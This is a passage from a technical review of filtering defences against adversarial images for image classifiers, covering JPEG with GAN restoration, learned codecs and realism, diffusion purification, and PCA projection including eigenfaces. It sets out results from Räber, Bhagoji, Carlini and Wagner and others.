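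Each restoration network is the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish restored images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce restorations that are hard to distinguish. The system can then compress images more strongly without passing obviously damaged ones to the classifier.

The design is also meant to make gradients hard to compute. The restoration network changes whenever the random quality does, so Ferrari and colleagues expect a gradient from one step of the attack to be wrong at the next. They acknowledge that BPDA can get around rounding or randomness alone, but argue that combining them helps prevent the attack. They report that switching networks with the quality was essential to the robustness they measured.

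That finding is consistent with either real protection or gradient masking. An attacker could use EOT over the random qualities, computing each gradient through the matching restoration network. The restoration networks are differentiable, so only JPEG's rounding needs a differentiable approximation. Each extra cycle adds computation but does not by itself remove any adversarial images.

Räber and colleagues found that an attacker who modelled one JPEG cycle defeated a system that ran 50 cycles without restoration. This result is discouraging for repeated compression with restoration networks, but it does not settle how well that defence works, because they did not test it.

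### Codecs made of neural networks

A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed cosine patterns with two neural networks. An encoder turns the image into a compact set of numbers and rounds them, and a decoder reconstructs a picture from the rounded numbers. Because the codec learns from natural images, it can produce convincing pictures from much smaller files than JPEG can.

In April 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues compared JPEG with two such codecs in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. ELIC is designed to compress efficiently with little distortion, while HiFiC uses a GAN to make its reconstructions look natural. The researchers used Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, on which their undefended networks were more than 99% accurate. The table gives accuracy in per cent under ten steps of iterated FGSM with a budget of 8/255. The adaptive attacker computed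 gradients through the codec or a differentiable version of JPEG.

| Filter | ResNet-50, unaware attacker | ResNet-50, adaptive attacker | Vision transformer, unaware attacker | Vision transformer, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – | 0.6 | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98.5 | 21.0 | 56.5 | 4.1 |
| ELIC | 98.1 | 29.3 | 96.8 | 19.6 |
| HiFiC | 96.2 | 20.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |

The learned codecs were much better than JPEG at protecting the transformer from an unaware attacker. Räber and colleagues concluded that learned codecs are a better defence than JPEG and remain substantially effective against an attacker with access to them. The second claim is hard to defend at this budget, because HiFiC's 8.0% accuracy on the transformer is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. ELIC did better at 4/255, keeping 54% accuracy on ResNet-50 and 50% on the transformer.

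The adaptive attack also used only the codec's own gradients, so it could not reveal gradient masking. As a result, Räber and colleagues reported that five rounds of JPEG raised accuracy at 8/255 to over 90%.

### The stricter tests of August 2025

In the follow-up, *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues tested learned codecs on ImageNet alongside plain JPEG. Two of the codecs they added, CRDR and MRIC, have a setting that controls how realistic the reconstructions are. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent at 4/255. As in the JPEG tests, the U-Net attack took 100 steps and the others took ten.

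| Codec | No attack | Unaware PGD | PGD through the codec | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| ELIC | 60.0 | 58.8 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 44.7 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 56.4 | 47.6 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8 | 51.0 | 26.7 | – | – |
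| MRIC, high realism | 63.1 | 59.3 | 39.0 | – | – |

Direct gradients can be misleading, as they are for the Hyperprior codec. PGD through the codec did not lower accuracy, although an attacker who ignored the codec reduced it to 48.8%. With a trained U-Net as a stand-in for the codec, accuracy fell to 1.0%. Räber and colleagues confirmed that the codec's gradient carried almost no useful information by replacing it with random numbers. After 400 steps, accuracy was 79.2% with random numbers and 78.9% with the real gradient.

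For the other codecs with both results, attacks using direct gradients worked better than those using either stand-in at this budget. This makes severe gradient masking less likely but does not rule out a milder form.

Räber and colleagues also designed an attack for the codecs with a realism setting. It computes gradients with the codec at a different realism setting from the defender's and keeps the setting that lowers accuracy the most. The attack reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR only from 35.9% to 34.5%.

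Increasing the number of attack steps made a larger difference. On a subset of 5,000 images, PGD through high-realism CRDR at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 36.1% after ten steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Doubling the steps from 200 to 400 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so this attack had nearly reached its limit. At 8/255, 400 steps reduced accuracy to 6.5%. Räber and colleagues did not combine 400 steps with the change of realism setting, so a stronger attack was possible.

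Even so, 19.2% is far more than the 0.3% that plain JPEG kept at 4/255 after the same number of steps.

### Realism as the source of the remaining robustness

Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realism, meaning how closely the codec's outputs as a group resemble natural images. This is different from distortion, the average difference between each reconstruction and its original. A blurred photograph may have low distortion but look unnatural, while a sharp picture with invented leaves on a tree may look natural but differ from the original in every leaf. Codecs that aim for both train with a loss of the form:

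loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the expected file size, and λ and β weight the other two terms. In theory, realism is the negative of a measure of the difference between the distribution of reconstructions and that of natural images.

They suggest that realism could help in two ways. A realistic codec avoids the artefacts that make compressed pictures unlike the classifier's training images, and it fills in plausible detail of its own, which can obscure the adversarial noise. This is close to the data-subspace hypothesis of Dziugaite and colleagues.

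The best evidence on the effect of realism comes from CRDR and MRIC, because each can produce different levels of realism with a single model. For both, accuracy under attack rose steadily with realism. When distortion was varied instead, accuracy was highest at an intermediate setting.

Part of the gain arises because higher realism also raised CRDR's accuracy on unaltered images, from 46% to 62%. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy roughly corrects for this. After 400 steps at 4/255, low-realism CRDR kept 17% of its clean accuracy and high-realism CRDR kept 31%. Realism still helps by this measure, but the ratio of high-realism to low-realism performance falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

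Comparing HiFiC with Hyperprior is less informative. Räber and colleagues treat HiFiC as the realistic version of a design and Hyperprior as the ordinary one, but Hyperprior's high clean accuracy suggests that it altered the images much less. It may therefore have preserved more of the perturbation, regardless of how realistic its output was.

They also argue that the remaining robustness does not come from gradient masking. Long attacks with large budgets defeat every codec except Hyperprior, which shows that the gradients contain useful information. Higher realism also did not make the loss change more erratically around attacked images. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.33 with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone.

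These findings suggest that realism adds no gradient masking, but CRDR still causes some at both settings. The loss was about six times as variable with CRDR as without it. At 16/255, BPDA with a U-Net reduced accuracy to 8.0%, while ten steps of PGD through the codec reduced it to 13.9%. When Räber and colleagues compressed images repeatedly with CRDR, attacks that modelled fewer rounds than the defender used were more effective than attacks that modelled every round. They acknowledge that standard PGD does not fully overcome the masking. The 19.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on CRDR's robust accuracy at 4/255.

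### Comparison with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also serve as filters. This method, called diffusion purification, is much slower than compression. According to Räber and colleagues, Lee and Kim's (2023) version takes more than an hour to process 100 images on one graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.

Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, the reported accuracy is 42.2% for Lee and Kim's diffusion method and 35.9% for high-realism CRDR, with clean accuracies of 66.2% and 61.7%. The diffusion results come from Lee and Kim's own paper, so the two methods were not run under the same conditions.

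They attacked a weaker version of that defence themselves, using a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and only 64 images, all of which the system had classified correctly beforehand. Because the filter is random, they used EOT, and accuracy varied from step to step, averaging 28.1% over the second half of the attack. Allowing for images that the system misclassifies without an attack, they put the overall accuracy at 19.9% and called this only slightly better than CRDR. CRDR kept less than half that, 8.9%, at the same budget and number of steps.

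The gap narrows under a stricter count, which includes only images that kept the correct label at every step. Only 14.1% of the 64 images did, which corresponds to about 10% overall. This count may be too harsh, because a random filter sometimes causes errors by chance. With so few images, the experiment gives only a rough idea of which method is more robust.

A larger test would take a lot of computing time, since one high-end graphics card could attack only about 16 images a day. BPDA with a U-Net failed completely at 8/255, probably because the diffusion model's output varies too much from one run to the next for the U-Net to approximate. Räber and colleagues point out that a defence is not robust just because its gradients take a lot of computation, and that Lee and Kim had not designed new attacks against their own method.

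### The cost, and classifiers that are already robust

High-realism CRDR, used as a filter, lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered images more than plain JPEG does. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 19 points with CRDR, from 80.6% to 61.7%, and about ten points with plain JPEG in the same tests.

Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers designed to withstand adversarial images. Accuracy under attack fell for all 11, whereas it should have risen if the codec removed perturbations that these classifiers could not handle. At 4/255, the classifiers had 58% to 71% accuracy without CRDR, and adding it lowered their accuracy by 3.9 to 6.0 points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Without any filter, all 11 were far more accurate under PGD than an ordinary ResNet-50 protected by CRDR.

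Räber and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Compression may discard features that robust classifiers have learned to use. Or these classifiers may have adapted too closely to clean ImageNet pictures and to the noise that PGD adds, so that any other change to the image makes them perform worse. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

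## How projection onto principal components works as a filter

Projection onto principal components keeps the part of an image that lies along a few chosen directions and removes the rest. Unlike JPEG and the learned codecs, it involves no rounding. *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (Turk and Pentland, 1991) popularised the method, using it to recognise faces. Turk and Pentland credited the idea to *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces* (Sirovich and Kirby, 1987), which used principal components to describe each face with a short list of numbers.

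### Eigenfaces

Sirovich and Kirby photographed 115 men, mostly undergraduates at Brown University, and lined up the pictures by the eyes and the middle of the face. Each picture had 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 numbers. The mean face, μ, is the pixel-by-pixel average of the pictures. Subtracting μ from a picture x leaves the deviation x − μ. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these deviations vary most.

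A direction, u, is a list of 16,384 numbers scaled to length 1. The coefficient of a picture x along u is uᵀ(x − μ), the sum of the products of matching entries of u and x − μ. The variance along u is the average squared coefficient. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

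These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix:

C = (1/M) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

Here M is the number of training pictures, and each entry of C measures how two pixels vary together. Multiplying an eigenvector u by C changes only its length, so Cu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. An eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so we can display it as a picture. For face data it looks like a ghostly face, and Turk and Pentland called it an eigenface.

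For pictures of this size, C has about 268 million entries, and Sirovich and Kirby considered its eigenvectors beyond the reach of any computer then in prospect. They used a shortcut that works when there are fewer pictures than pixels. If the deviations are the columns of a matrix A, then C equals AAᵀ apart from the factor 1/M. The matrix AᵀA has only M rows and M columns, and its eigenvectors v lead to those of the large matrix:

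AᵀAv = λv, and therefore AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av)

Multiplying v by A and rescaling the result to length 1 gives an eigenface. With 16 training faces, Turk and Pentland solved a 16 by 16 problem instead of a 16,384 by 16,384 one. The deviations add up to zero, so M pictures give at most M − 1 components with any variance, and 16 faces give at most 15 eigenfaces.

Sirovich and Kirby needed about 40 leading coefficients to reproduce a face, cropped to the eyes and nose, to within 3%. They also tested three people who were not in the training collection. Forty coefficients left errors of 2.4% and 3.9% for two women, and 7.8% for the third person, whose picture was taken in deliberately poor light. The components fit pictures like those in the training collection best, which also matters when the projection is used as a filter.

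To recognise a person, Turk and Pentland computed the coefficients of a new picture and looked for the known person whose coefficients were most similar. They tested this with seven eigenfaces on more than 2,500 pictures of 16 people. The system named the right person in 96% of cases when only the lighting differed from the training pictures, 85% when the head's orientation differed and 64% when the head's size differed.

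### Distance from face space

Turk and Pentland called the set of pictures that the eigenfaces can reproduce "face space". The coefficients don't measure anything outside this space, so a picture that looks nothing like a face can have the same coefficients as one that does. The system therefore also measured the distance between each picture and its projection onto face space, and rejected the picture if the distance was too large. In one illustration, the relative distances were 29.8 and 58.5 for two training faces and 5,217.4 for an image that was not a face.

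A filter throws away this remainder, which the eigenface system used as evidence. (Some researchers later looked there for signs of adversarial perturbations.)

*Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* (Turk, 2013) describes how the eigenface project began with Arbitron, a television ratings company that wanted a set-top box to recognise who was watching. The designers had "little concern for intentional deception by users", and according to the 1991 paper, a disguise would fool the system. That paper also includes an early example of repair by projection, using eigenfaces to fill in the hidden part of a partly covered face. Researchers began using the projection as a defence against adversarial images about 25 years later.

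### The projection formula and its two uses

Let Uₖ be the matrix whose columns are the k leading principal components. The filtered image is:

x̂ = μ + UₖUₖᵀ(x − μ)

Multiplying the deviation by Uₖᵀ gives the k coefficients. Multiplying those by Uₖ and adding the mean turns them back into an image, and applying the filter again leaves that image unchanged.

If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the filtered image changes by UₖUₖᵀδ, regardless of the original image. The projection keeps the part of δ that lies in the subspace spanned by the retained components (δ∥) and removes the perpendicular part (δ⊥). This is the same split as in the data-subspace hypothesis, with the span of the retained components standing in for the set of natural images.

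A defender can either train a new classifier on the k coefficients or rebuild the full-sized image x̂ and classify that. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) described both methods in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* and retrained the classifier for each. The two methods give identical classifiers for a linear support vector machine (SVM), which scores an image with a weighted total and is trained to keep the weights small. Training on the coefficients is faster because there are fewer numbers to process.

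A rebuilt image has the same format as the original, so it also works with an existing classifier without retraining. Shaham and colleagues used PCA in this way, keeping 36 components in their row-based version and 13 of 169 in their version based on 13-by-13-pixel patches. Because they fitted the components to each incoming image, the perturbation can affect which directions the filter keeps. The formulas here assume the defender fixes the components in advance.

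### What happens to a random perturbation

The retained dimension k determines how much of the picture and how much of the perturbation get through. Defenders often choose it by the share of variance they want to keep:

(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Here d is the number of pixel values in an image. Bhagoji and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, so d is 784. They needed 331 components to keep 99% of the variance.

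A random perturbation has no preferred direction. If it changes each pixel independently by the same typical amount, then on average each of the 784 components receives 1/784 of its squared length. Keeping k components leaves k/784 of the squared length, so the typical length that survives is √(k/784) of the original:

| Retained dimension k | Share of length that survives |
|---|---|
| 331 | 65% |
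| 100 | 36% |
| 40 | 23% |
| 25 | 18% |

For example, randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with an L2 size of 2.8. Projection with k = 25 reduces that size to about 0.5.

The variance of digit images is spread unevenly over the components, so the filter removes proportionally more of the random perturbation than of the digit. But the filter that keeps 99% of the variance still lets through 65% of the perturbation's length. Stronger protection requires keeping fewer components (a smaller k), which loses some detail.

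These figures do not apply to a designed perturbation. Projection keeps the part that lies along the retained components and removes the rest, so at any k, anywhere from none to all of the perturbation can survive.

### Why a classifier's weights matter

Bhagoji and colleagues argue that, for linear classifiers, the low-variance components are especially useful to an attacker. Their argument starts from the score of a classifier with two classes. Writing zᵢ for the image's coefficient along component i and aᵢ for the classifier's weight on it, the score is:

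score = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_d·z_d + b

The classifier chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A coefficient typically varies by √λᵢ, so component i moves the score by about |aᵢ|√λᵢ. A low-variance component therefore needs a larger weight, in proportion to 1/√λᵢ, to have as much influence as a high-variance one. If one component varies by 1 and another by 0.02, the second needs a weight 50 times as large.

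The smallest perturbation that changes the label, measured by L2 size, is:

|score| / √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_d²)

Large weights make this distance small. The best perturbation mostly changes the components with the largest weights, because a change of a given size affects the score most there. Low-variance coefficients differ little between ordinary images, but an attacker can change them as easily as any others.

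Removing the low-variance components also removes the classifier's weights on them. The classifier loses some information, but according to Bhagoji and colleagues the attacker loses far more. They checked the premise by training a linear SVM on MNIST and plotting its weights. Many low-variance components had large weights, and the weights tended to fall as the variance rose. The main exception was the first principal component, which had the largest weight because it is closely aligned with the difference between the class averages. When they trained the SVM on only the leading components, the relationship between variance and weight mostly disappeared.

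Bhagoji and colleagues argue that the projection makes a difference even though a linear classifier, or the first layer of a neural network, could learn to ignore these components by itself. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on clean images, so it gives the classifier no reason to ignore a component that improves that accuracy. The argument is weaker for neural networks, because their response to a component is not set by a single fixed weight. Bhagoji and colleagues expect the same intuition to hold for networks, but they rely on experiments to support it.

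### Anti-whitening

Bhagoji and colleagues also proposed a softer version that keeps every component but shrinks those with low variance. It multiplies each coefficient by a power of its variance before training:

zᵢ → λᵢ^(c/2) · zᵢ

Bhagoji and colleagues call this anti-whitening. Whitening, a standard operation, divides each coefficient by √λᵢ so that all components vary equally, whereas anti-whitening increases the differences in their variance. Setting c = 0 changes nothing, and larger values of c make the low-variance components harder to use. The researchers tried c = 1, 2 and 3.

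Ordinary SVM training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, aᵢ². Anti-whitening is equivalent to leaving the images unchanged and changing the penalty to the sum of aᵢ²/λᵢᶜ, where λᵢ is the variance of component i. The penalty on a component with a variance of 1 stays the same. A component with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a variance of 0.0004, so its penalty becomes 2,500 times as large with c = 1 and 6.25 million times as large with c = 2. Projection corresponds to an infinite penalty on the components it drops.

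Anti-whitening is reversible as long as every component has some variance, so it removes no information and blocks no direction of attack. A classifier with large enough weights could undo it completely. Any gain in robustness comes from how training responds to the rescaled coefficients, so there is no reason to expect a benefit without retraining.

Face recognition can call for amplifying small differences along low-variance components instead of removing them. The lecture notes *Eigenfaces for Face Detection/Recognition* mention reports that matching works better when each squared difference between coefficients is divided by λᵢ, a step called whitening. This can help to tell cooperative people apart, but it also gives an attacker more influence over the result.

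### A two-component example

Suppose that images have only two components and belong to two equally common classes. Within each class, the coefficients of the two components are independent and normally distributed. Along component 1, the class averages are +2 and −2, and the standard deviation within each class is 1. Along component 2, the averages are +0.1 and −0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.02.

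Component 2 varies much less overall but separates the classes better, because its class averages are five standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with two for component 1. The most accurate linear classifier weights each component in proportion to its class average divided by its variance within the class, so the weights are 2/1 = 2 for component 1 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250 for component 2. The classifier's accuracy is almost exactly 100%.

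The average image in the positive class has a score of 2 × 2 + 250 × 0.1 = 29. The length of the weight vector is about 250, so a perturbation of size 29/250, or about 0.12, is enough to reach the boundary. Nearly all of that change is along component 2.

If the defender drops component 2 and retrains, the classifier can use only the sign of component 1. It is then right for 97.7% of images, a loss of about two percentage points. But an attacker now has to move a typical image by 2 instead of about 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the best possible attack at several L2 budgets:

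| Budget | Both components | Component 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| 0.1 | 77.1 | 97.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 84.1 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

(PCA fitted to both classes together would tilt the two directions by about two degrees, because the class averages differ along both. This hardly changes the results for the projected classifier.)

The example favours the defender because component 1 is almost sufficient for classification. The projection makes the classifier more robust by removing information that was accurate but easy to change. It does not make the remaining component harder to attack, and a budget of 2 still reduces accuracy to 50%.

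### When the label depends on a low-variance component

PCA does not use the labels of the training images. It ranks directions by how much the images vary along them, whether or not that variation is related to the classes.

Suppose component 1 has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. It might represent the brightness of the room. Component 2 is the same as before, with averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses component 2 is almost always right, but a perturbation of 0.1 is enough to fool it on a typical image. PCA with k = 1 keeps only component 1, so accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing. Retraining cannot help, because the filtered images contain no information about the class.

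Something similar can happen with real faces. In *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces*, Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) tried to determine whether a person was wearing glasses. With ten eigenfaces, the error rate was 52.6%, about the same as guessing. When they instead used the labels to choose a single direction that separated the two groups as much as possible relative to the variation within each, the error rate fell to 5.3%.

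The experiment shows that the directions with the most variance can be poor ones for a particular task. The ten coefficients may still have contained some information about glasses. Belhumeur and colleagues gave each picture the label of the most similar training picture, and differences between people may have overwhelmed a weak signal that a better classifier might have found.

Lighting causes a related problem. Belhumeur and colleagues trained on faces lit from near the front and tested on faces lit from about 45 degrees away. The error rate in identifying people was 41.5% with the first ten components and 27.7% with components 4 to 13. The three components with the most variance evidently did more harm than good here, and a PCA filter would always keep them. Keeping them need not hurt a classifier that can learn to ignore lighting, but when k is small they displace components that could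 be more useful.

### What the adaptive attacker loses

An adaptive attacker computes the gradient of the loss through the projection. Because the projection is linear, the chain rule gives the exact answer:

∇ₓ L(x̂, y) = UₖUₖᵀ · ∇L(x̂, y)

The gradient on the right is the bare classifier's gradient at the filtered image. Multiplying by UₖUₖᵀ removes only its part along the discarded components. If the classifier takes coefficients instead of a rebuilt image, the attacker multiplies the gradient with respect to those coefficients by Uₖ. Either way, the attacker doesn't need to approximate the filter. Bhagoji and colleagues added the projection to the network as an extra linear layer and ran ordinary attacks on the whole system.

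The defence can therefore help only by making the attacker use a larger perturbation. Bhagoji and colleagues say that this is their aim and that they are not trying to make adversarial images harder to compute. The projection causes no gradient masking by itself, although the classifier that follows it might.

A rough calculation shows how much larger the perturbation might have to be. Suppose the defender puts a rebuilding filter in front of a linear classifier without retraining it, and the classifier's gradient is spread evenly over all 784 components of an MNIST image. If the filter keeps k = 25 components, it leaves √(25/784) of the gradient's length. An adaptive attacker who aims along this shorter gradient needs an L2 budget about 5.6 times as large to change the score by the same amount as without the filter.

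An attacker who is unaware of the filter follows the original gradient and puts most of the perturbation into components that the filter discards. Only 25/784 of the effect on the score remains, so the attacker needs a perturbation about 31 times as large. This calculation is only a guide, because a real gradient may be larger in either the retained or the discarded components, and retraining changes the gradient.

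The gap is much wider in the earlier two-component example. An unaware attacker targets the classifier with weights of 2 and 250, so only 0.8% of the perturbation's length lies along component 1. This attacker would need a perturbation of about 250 to move component 1 by the necessary 2, while an adaptive attacker would need only 2. Testing only against unaware attackers would therefore overstate the perturbation needed to defeat the filter by a factor of about 125.

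Shaham and colleagues derived a more general form of the adaptive attack, called the filtered gradient attack. It applies to any filter that keeps some of a set of perpendicular patterns, such as principal components, low frequencies or coarse wavelets. The attacker multiplies the network's gradient by D·Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the retained patterns. For PCA, this matrix is the same as UₖUₖᵀ, and the attack differs from the adaptive attack only in computing the gradient at the unfiltered image. In each case, the perturbation stays within the part of the image that the filter is meant to keep.

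### Comparison with JPEG

PCA and JPEG both express an image as a combination of patterns and favour some patterns over others. Projection keeps some coefficients exactly and removes the rest, however large they are. JPEG rounds coefficients, so its effect on a change to a coefficient also depends on the size of the change and the coefficient's original value. Rounding can increase the L2 size of a perturbation, but projection never does, and it has no rounding boundaries for an adaptive attacker to exploit.

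PCA learns its patterns from a collection of images, and each pattern covers the whole picture, so it works best when the images are aligned, as faces and digits can be. In ordinary photographs, a lizard may appear anywhere and at any size, so a few whole-image patterns cannot describe it well. PCA is also hard to apply to large images. For a colour picture with 146,523 values, the covariance matrix has about 21 billion entries, and 1,000 components take about 147 million numbers to store. JPEG avoids both problems by applying the same 64 fixed patterns to every small block.

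The cosine patterns JPEG uses are closely related to principal components. In *How I Came Up with the Discrete Cosine Transform*, Ahmed (1991) explains that he was looking for a fast approximation to the Karhunen-Loève transform, another name for PCA. That transform was the best by mean squared error, but there was no efficient algorithm for computing it. Ahmed noticed that its patterns closely resembled cosines when neighbouring pixels were strongly correlated. He developed the DCT with T. Natarajan and K. R. Rao, and they published it in January 1974.

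The comparison relies on a simple model of an image in which the correlation between two pixels in a row is ρ raised to the power of the distance between them. With ρ = 0.95, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, and pixels two apart about 0.90. For a row of eight pixels, the first principal component then accounts for 87.9% of the total variance, and the flat pattern of the DCT accounts for 87.8%. Flickner and Ahmed proved in 1982 that the principal components become the DCT patterns as ρ approaches one, according to Wang and Mukherjee.

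For small blocks of ordinary photographs, JPEG rounds coefficients along directions close to those PCA would find. Both filters preserve slowly varying patterns best because these account for most of the variation between neighbouring pixels.

Projection resembles JPEG less closely when the images in a collection are aligned, so that a pixel's position matters. In MNIST, the digits sit in the centre and the corners are almost always blank. The leading principal components therefore have values near zero in the corners, and projection removes most of a bright patch there. JPEG uses the same patterns and step sizes in every block, so it preserves the patch as well as it would anywhere else.

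## What PCA projection achieved and how it was answered

Bhagoji and colleagues tested projection on two datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits. The other dataset contains motion-sensor readings from smartphones that 30 people carried during six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. Each sensor sample has 561 features. The researchers trained on data from 21 of the people and tested on data from the other nine.

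They fitted PCA to the training data and trained a new classifier for each retained dimension k. The classifiers were simple by the standards of 2017. A linear SVM was 91.5% accurate on the digits and 96.7% on the sensor data. A fully connected network (each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer) with two hidden layers of 100 units reached about 97.5% on the digits.

### Results for linear classifiers

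Bhagoji and colleagues could use the best possible attack on a linear classifier, because the smallest L2 perturbation that changes its label has an exact formula. The attacker who was unaware of the defence had a perfect copy of the SVM trained without projection. The white-box attacker applied the same formula to the projected SVM. The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of correctly classified examples that the attack turned into errors.

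| Data | Attacker | L2 budget | No projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | unaware | 0.5 | 99 | 2 (k = 80) |
| Digits | unaware | 1.0 | 100 | 3.4 (k = 80) |
| Digits | white-box | 0.5 | 99.0 | 19.8 (k = 80) |
| Digits | white-box | 1.3 | 100 | 66.7 (k = 40) |
| Phone sensors | white-box | 0.5 | 77.3 | 48.3 (k = 70) |

An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, changes each pixel by about 4.6 levels out of 255. At that budget, an attacker who knew about the projection succeeded about ten times as often as one who didn't. The SVM with projection still had a robust accuracy of about 73% over the whole test set, compared with less than 1% without projection.

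The unaware attacker's success depended heavily on k. At a budget of 1.0, it was 56.7% with k = 331, which keeps 99% of the variance, and 5.9% with k = 100. Lowering k further reduced it only slightly, to 4.4% with k = 30 and 1.4% with k = 10. Keeping 99% of the variance is a common rule of thumb, but here it left most of the attack working.

The gain can also be measured by how much larger the perturbation has to be. A white-box attacker needed an L2 budget of 0.16 to make the original SVM misclassify half the digits, and 0.95 with k = 80, 5.9 times as much. The effect was smaller on the sensor data, where the budget for a 90% attack success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.93, a factor of 1.4 (the paper rounds this up to 2).

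Projection cost the classifiers little accuracy on unaltered digits until k became small:

| Retained dimension k | Network, % | Linear SVM, % |
|---|---|---|
| no projection | 97.5 | 91.5 |
| 331 | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| 100 | 97.4 | 90.9 |
| 80 | 97.3 | 90.6 |
| 40 | 96.7 | 89.0 |

The SVM lost 0.9 percentage points at k = 80. The paper's summary of results lists a loss of 0.22 points, but that is the network's figure for the same k. On the sensor data, the loss was 2.3 points at k = 70.

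### Results for small networks

No formula gives the smallest perturbation for a neural network, so Bhagoji and colleagues used three attacks, each assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the projection. The first was FGSM. The second, the fast gradient attack, takes a single step of length ε along the gradient itself, which suits an L2 budget better than FGSM does. The third and strongest was Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack. The table gives the success rates in per cent on the digits, with k = 40.

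| Attack | Budget | No projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | L2, 1.0 | 41.4 | 16.7 |
| Fast gradient | L2, 1.5 | 72.4 | 39.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2, 1.0 | about 65 | 29.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2, 1.5 | about 90 | 63.8 |
| FGSM | L∞, 0.05 | 41.6 | 10.1 |
| FGSM | L∞, 0.11 | 91.6 | 48.9 |

With projection, the attacks needed budgets 1.5 to 2.2 times as large to reach a 60% success rate. The FGSM results are the most encouraging, as the attacker had to raise the budget from 0.11 to 0.23 to fool the classifier on 90% of the images. The researchers judged that an FGSM perturbation starts to be visible on these digits at about 0.15 and is very obvious above 0.2. But at 0.11, where the change is hard to see, FGSM still fooled the classifier on almost half the images, and FGSM is a weak test because it is a single-step attack.

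An attacker who knew neither the target network nor the filter was also tested, using images made for the undefended two-layer network against a larger one with three layers of 200 units. At an L2 budget of 1.5, projection with k = 40 reduced the attack's success rate from 51.2% to 13.2%.

Anti-whitening, which shrinks low-variance components instead of removing them, did slightly better than projection overall. At a budget of 1.5, the fast gradient attack succeeded on 34.4% of images with anti-whitening (c = 2) and 39.2% with projection. Accuracy on clean digits was 97.3% with anti-whitening and 96.7% with projection.

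### The experiments behind the headline claims

In their introduction, Bhagoji and colleagues claim that projection forces attackers to use perturbations up to five times as large and cuts their success rates by a factor of 2 to 50, while reducing the classifier's accuracy by 0.5% to 2%. They present these as findings for an attacker with complete knowledge of the system.

The factor of five holds for the linear SVM on digits, and even slightly understates the result. For the networks, the factor was about two at best. The factor of 50 comes from the drop from 99% to 2%, measured against an attacker unaware of the defence. Against white-box attackers, the success rate fell by factors ranging from 1.4 to about five, with the largest reduction again for the SVM. The accuracy claim is roughly right, although the settings with the largest gains did not always lose the least accuracy. The SVM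 with k = 40, for example, lost 2.5 points.

Later in the paper, Bhagoji and colleagues say more cautiously that the defence does not completely solve the problem, and they suggest combining it with other defences. They also tried a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans an image with small filters and so uses the arrangement of neighbouring pixels. Without projection it was 98.9% accurate, better than any of their other classifiers, but projection improved its security only marginally. They thought PCA probably reduced the local information available to the convolutional layers.

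This admission is important, though it appears near the end of the paper, because most of the image classifiers in the JPEG experiments are convolutional. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate classifiers for MNIST are also convolutional.

### Carlini and Wagner's test of 26 models

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the same two-layer network and trained 26 versions, with k ranging from 9 to all 784 dimensions. Versions with more than 25 dimensions were at least 97% accurate, and those with fewer were less accurate. Using full knowledge of the projection, they then ran their L2 attack on every version to produce chosen wrong labels, and measured the average size of the perturbation needed.

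The version with k = 25 was the hardest to attack, requiring a perturbation nearly three times as large as the version with all 784 dimensions. Bhagoji and colleagues had found a smaller improvement with the same kind of attack, but they used k = 40, accepted any wrong label and compared the perturbation sizes needed for a fixed success rate, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless concluded that the defence was not secure, because even the k = 25 version was easier to fool than almost any undefended CNN. The undefended CNN was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Someone protecting a digit classifier would therefore gain more by switching to a CNN than by adding the projection.

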